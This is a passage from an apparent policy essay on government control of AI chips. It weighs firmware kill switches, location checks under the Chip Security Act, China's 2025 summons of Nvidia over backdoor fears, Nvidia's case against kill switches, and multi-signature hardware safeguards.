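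A trial of new firmware would catch only a crude attack. Suppose 1% of an operator's chips are on a government's list, and the operator tests the firmware on ten chips chosen at random. The chance that none of the ten is on the list is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The firmware could also do nothing until a set date, and then even a trial on every chip would show no fault if it ended before that date.

Large customers can also buy from other suppliers. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Stratechery, a technology newsletter, describes Nvidia as fighting commoditisation in its sales to the biggest cloud companies while running "the whole stack" for everyone else. Nvidia would hesitate to sign any firmware that might drive those companies away. But they are mostly American, and the US government has little reason to disable their chips. Smaller foreign operators are more likely targets,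 and they are less able to check the firmware or change suppliers. The power of large customers therefore makes it harder for the government to put a secret flaw in everybody's firmware, but does little to protect a foreign company it has singled out.

### Harm that shows at once

Lavabit's customers would not have noticed that the FBI had the company's keys, but operators would notice a shutdown at once, even if a gag order kept the vendor silent. A government can use a secret wiretap for years, but it can surprise foreign buyers with a mass shutdown only once, so it is less likely to order one in normal times. In a war, it may consider the loss of future sales acceptable.

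A shutdown would also harm people outside the dispute. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a switch for the whole chip too drastic for many threats because it would disrupt other work on the same system, and proposes continuous control in the hardware instead. This would do less damage but be easier to hide, since an operator whose chips lost a tenth of their speed might blame heat or faulty software.

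### China questions Nvidia

In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy export rules. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

The regulator gave two reasons, according to TRT World. The first was that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, which was true, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The second was that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (CTV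 News).

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator that summoned Nvidia had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for their market. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had approved only limited imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reported, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

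Fear of American control was probably a real but secondary reason that Nvidia lost the Chinese market. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that permission to sell H200s did not appear to be changing that policy. The fear gave Beijing a respectable reason for a policy it already favoured. Beijing also let several large internet companies obtain about 10,000 H200s each, which would be reckless if it firmly believed that Washington could switch them off. Chinese buyers also kept paying smugglers for Nvidia chips, although smuggled chips are the ones Washington would most want to disable.

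China's reaction has a close Western precedent. In 2018 Australia barred vendors from its 5G networks if they were likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", which in practice meant Huawei. The risk that China might compel the company was enough for the ban, and Australia did not have to find a backdoor. By the same reasoning, a buyer may distrust Nvidia because of American law, even if the company describes its chips accurately.

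There is little evidence of lost sales outside China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology, and Transformer reported a worry that the controls could make Huawei the more attractive supplier. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's worldwide, so most buyers would have to accept the controls or go without the chips. Their choices will be better evidence of trust once they have a real alternative.

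### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia answered its critics in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which mainly argues that a hard-wired switch would be a single point of failure. Any hacker or hostile state that learned to operate it could stop GPUs in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and data centres, and Nvidia could not remove it from chips already sold. The company compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compared Nvidia's stand to Tim Cook's against the FBI.

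Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip for telephones whose keys the government kept in escrow. Researchers found flaws in it and users did not trust it. The best-known flaw, however, hurt the government by letting users keep officials out. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a 16-bit check protected the data field officials used to identify the right key, so a user could forge a valid field in about 65,000 tries. Chip licences might fail in the same way.

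The main argument against a built-in switch is sound but incomplete. A thief would need only the command to use the switch, whereas without one the thief would need to have Nvidia's signing key, write disabling firmware and get customers to install it. But the signing key is already a single point of failure, so leaving out the switch reduces the danger without removing it.

Nvidia distinguished hardware switches from optional software that customers control. That distinction is harder to maintain now that foreign neoclouds must run Nvidia's location software to buy its GPUs. The software still cannot stop a chip from running, but it is not optional for a buyer with no other supplier.

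### Location checks without a switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that Nvidia is attacking something they have not proposed. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that a ping-based check measures only how long a chip takes to answer. It cannot slow the chip or see what it is computing, whereas officials with the Clipper keys could listen to calls. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) makes a similar case.

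Supporters also say the checks would increase exports, because officials who cannot tell where chips go have to either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. This argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of lost sales, provided officials relax the limits once they have the checks.

The CAIS Action Fund overstates the Act's effect when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring them. The clause would not stop Nvidia from building a kill switch, or the Commerce Department from seeking one under another law.

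Critics also question the technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Nvidia privately told Congressman Bill Foster that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tech Policy Press published a better objection, that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This limits what location checks can find, but a chip found in Shenzhen is still a useful lead.

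The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that the Act could lead to licensing of advanced GPUs. Foster, who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate these GPUs, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. Congress would have to vote on that bill separately, but licensing would be much easier to add to a system that already identifies and locates each chip.

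### Limits built into the chip

Some researchers think engineers can build controls that a government could not easily abuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues for strong protections against such abuse, but concedes that monitoring might give governments too much control. One protection would be to require several approvals, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which certain operations would need the agreement of all or most of a set of governments. Engineers could also give each function its own key, so that a key for signing location replies could not sign firmware or licences.

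If firmware enforces a requirement for several signatures, whoever signs the firmware can remove that requirement. The rules therefore have to be built into hardware that no update can change, which also makes any mistake permanent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks it proposes could stop legitimate use.

Phone makers solved a similar problem by requiring the owner's passcode before a locked phone would accept new firmware or unlock its data. This worked because the design was meant to protect the owner. A chip control aimed at smugglers has to work against the owner's wishes, so letting owners refuse updates would protect smugglers as well as honest customers. Designers can instead require other governments to consent to updates, but foreign companies would then depend on those governments to defend them.

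### A key in a crisis

The most pessimistic view is that a government in a crisis will commandeer any key that can stop chips, whatever the key's designers intended. Its proponents can point out that the Justice Department raised the possibility of taking Apple's signing key, and that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. A rule against misuse depends on courts and officials who may be under great pressure to set it aside.

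In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to do so, and the owners got their mills back. The case shows that courts can restrain a president even in wartime. But a forced signature could disable thousands of chips in a day, and a ruling eight weeks later would come too late for anyone who had needed them.

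This argument is strongest against a key held by one company in one country. It is weaker if rival states must all sign, because they are least likely to agree in a crisis, although any of them could still refuse to sign. The argument also does not show that having no special key would be safe, because Nvidia would still have its firmware key.

### Evidence that would favour each view

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
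|---|---|---|
| Kill switches and backdoors endanger everyone | Intruders use a vendor's control system to stop lawful customers' machines | Outside experts attack a built-in switch for years and cannot operate it |
| Location checks need no switch | The checks expose smuggling for several years, and no government uses them to disable chips | Congress turns the location system into a licensing system |
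| Design can limit what governments do | Attackers who hold the vendor's firmware key still cannot exceed a chip's permitted functions | A government quietly obtains every signature it needs |
| Governments will commandeer the keys in a crisis | A vendor reveals an emergency order to use its keys | A government with a usable off-switch goes through a serious conflict without using it |

Nobody could hide a mass shutdown, so if years pass without one, that counts against the pessimists. Outsiders could conclude very little from an absence of reports about copied keys or secret exemptions, because neither leaves such a visible trace.
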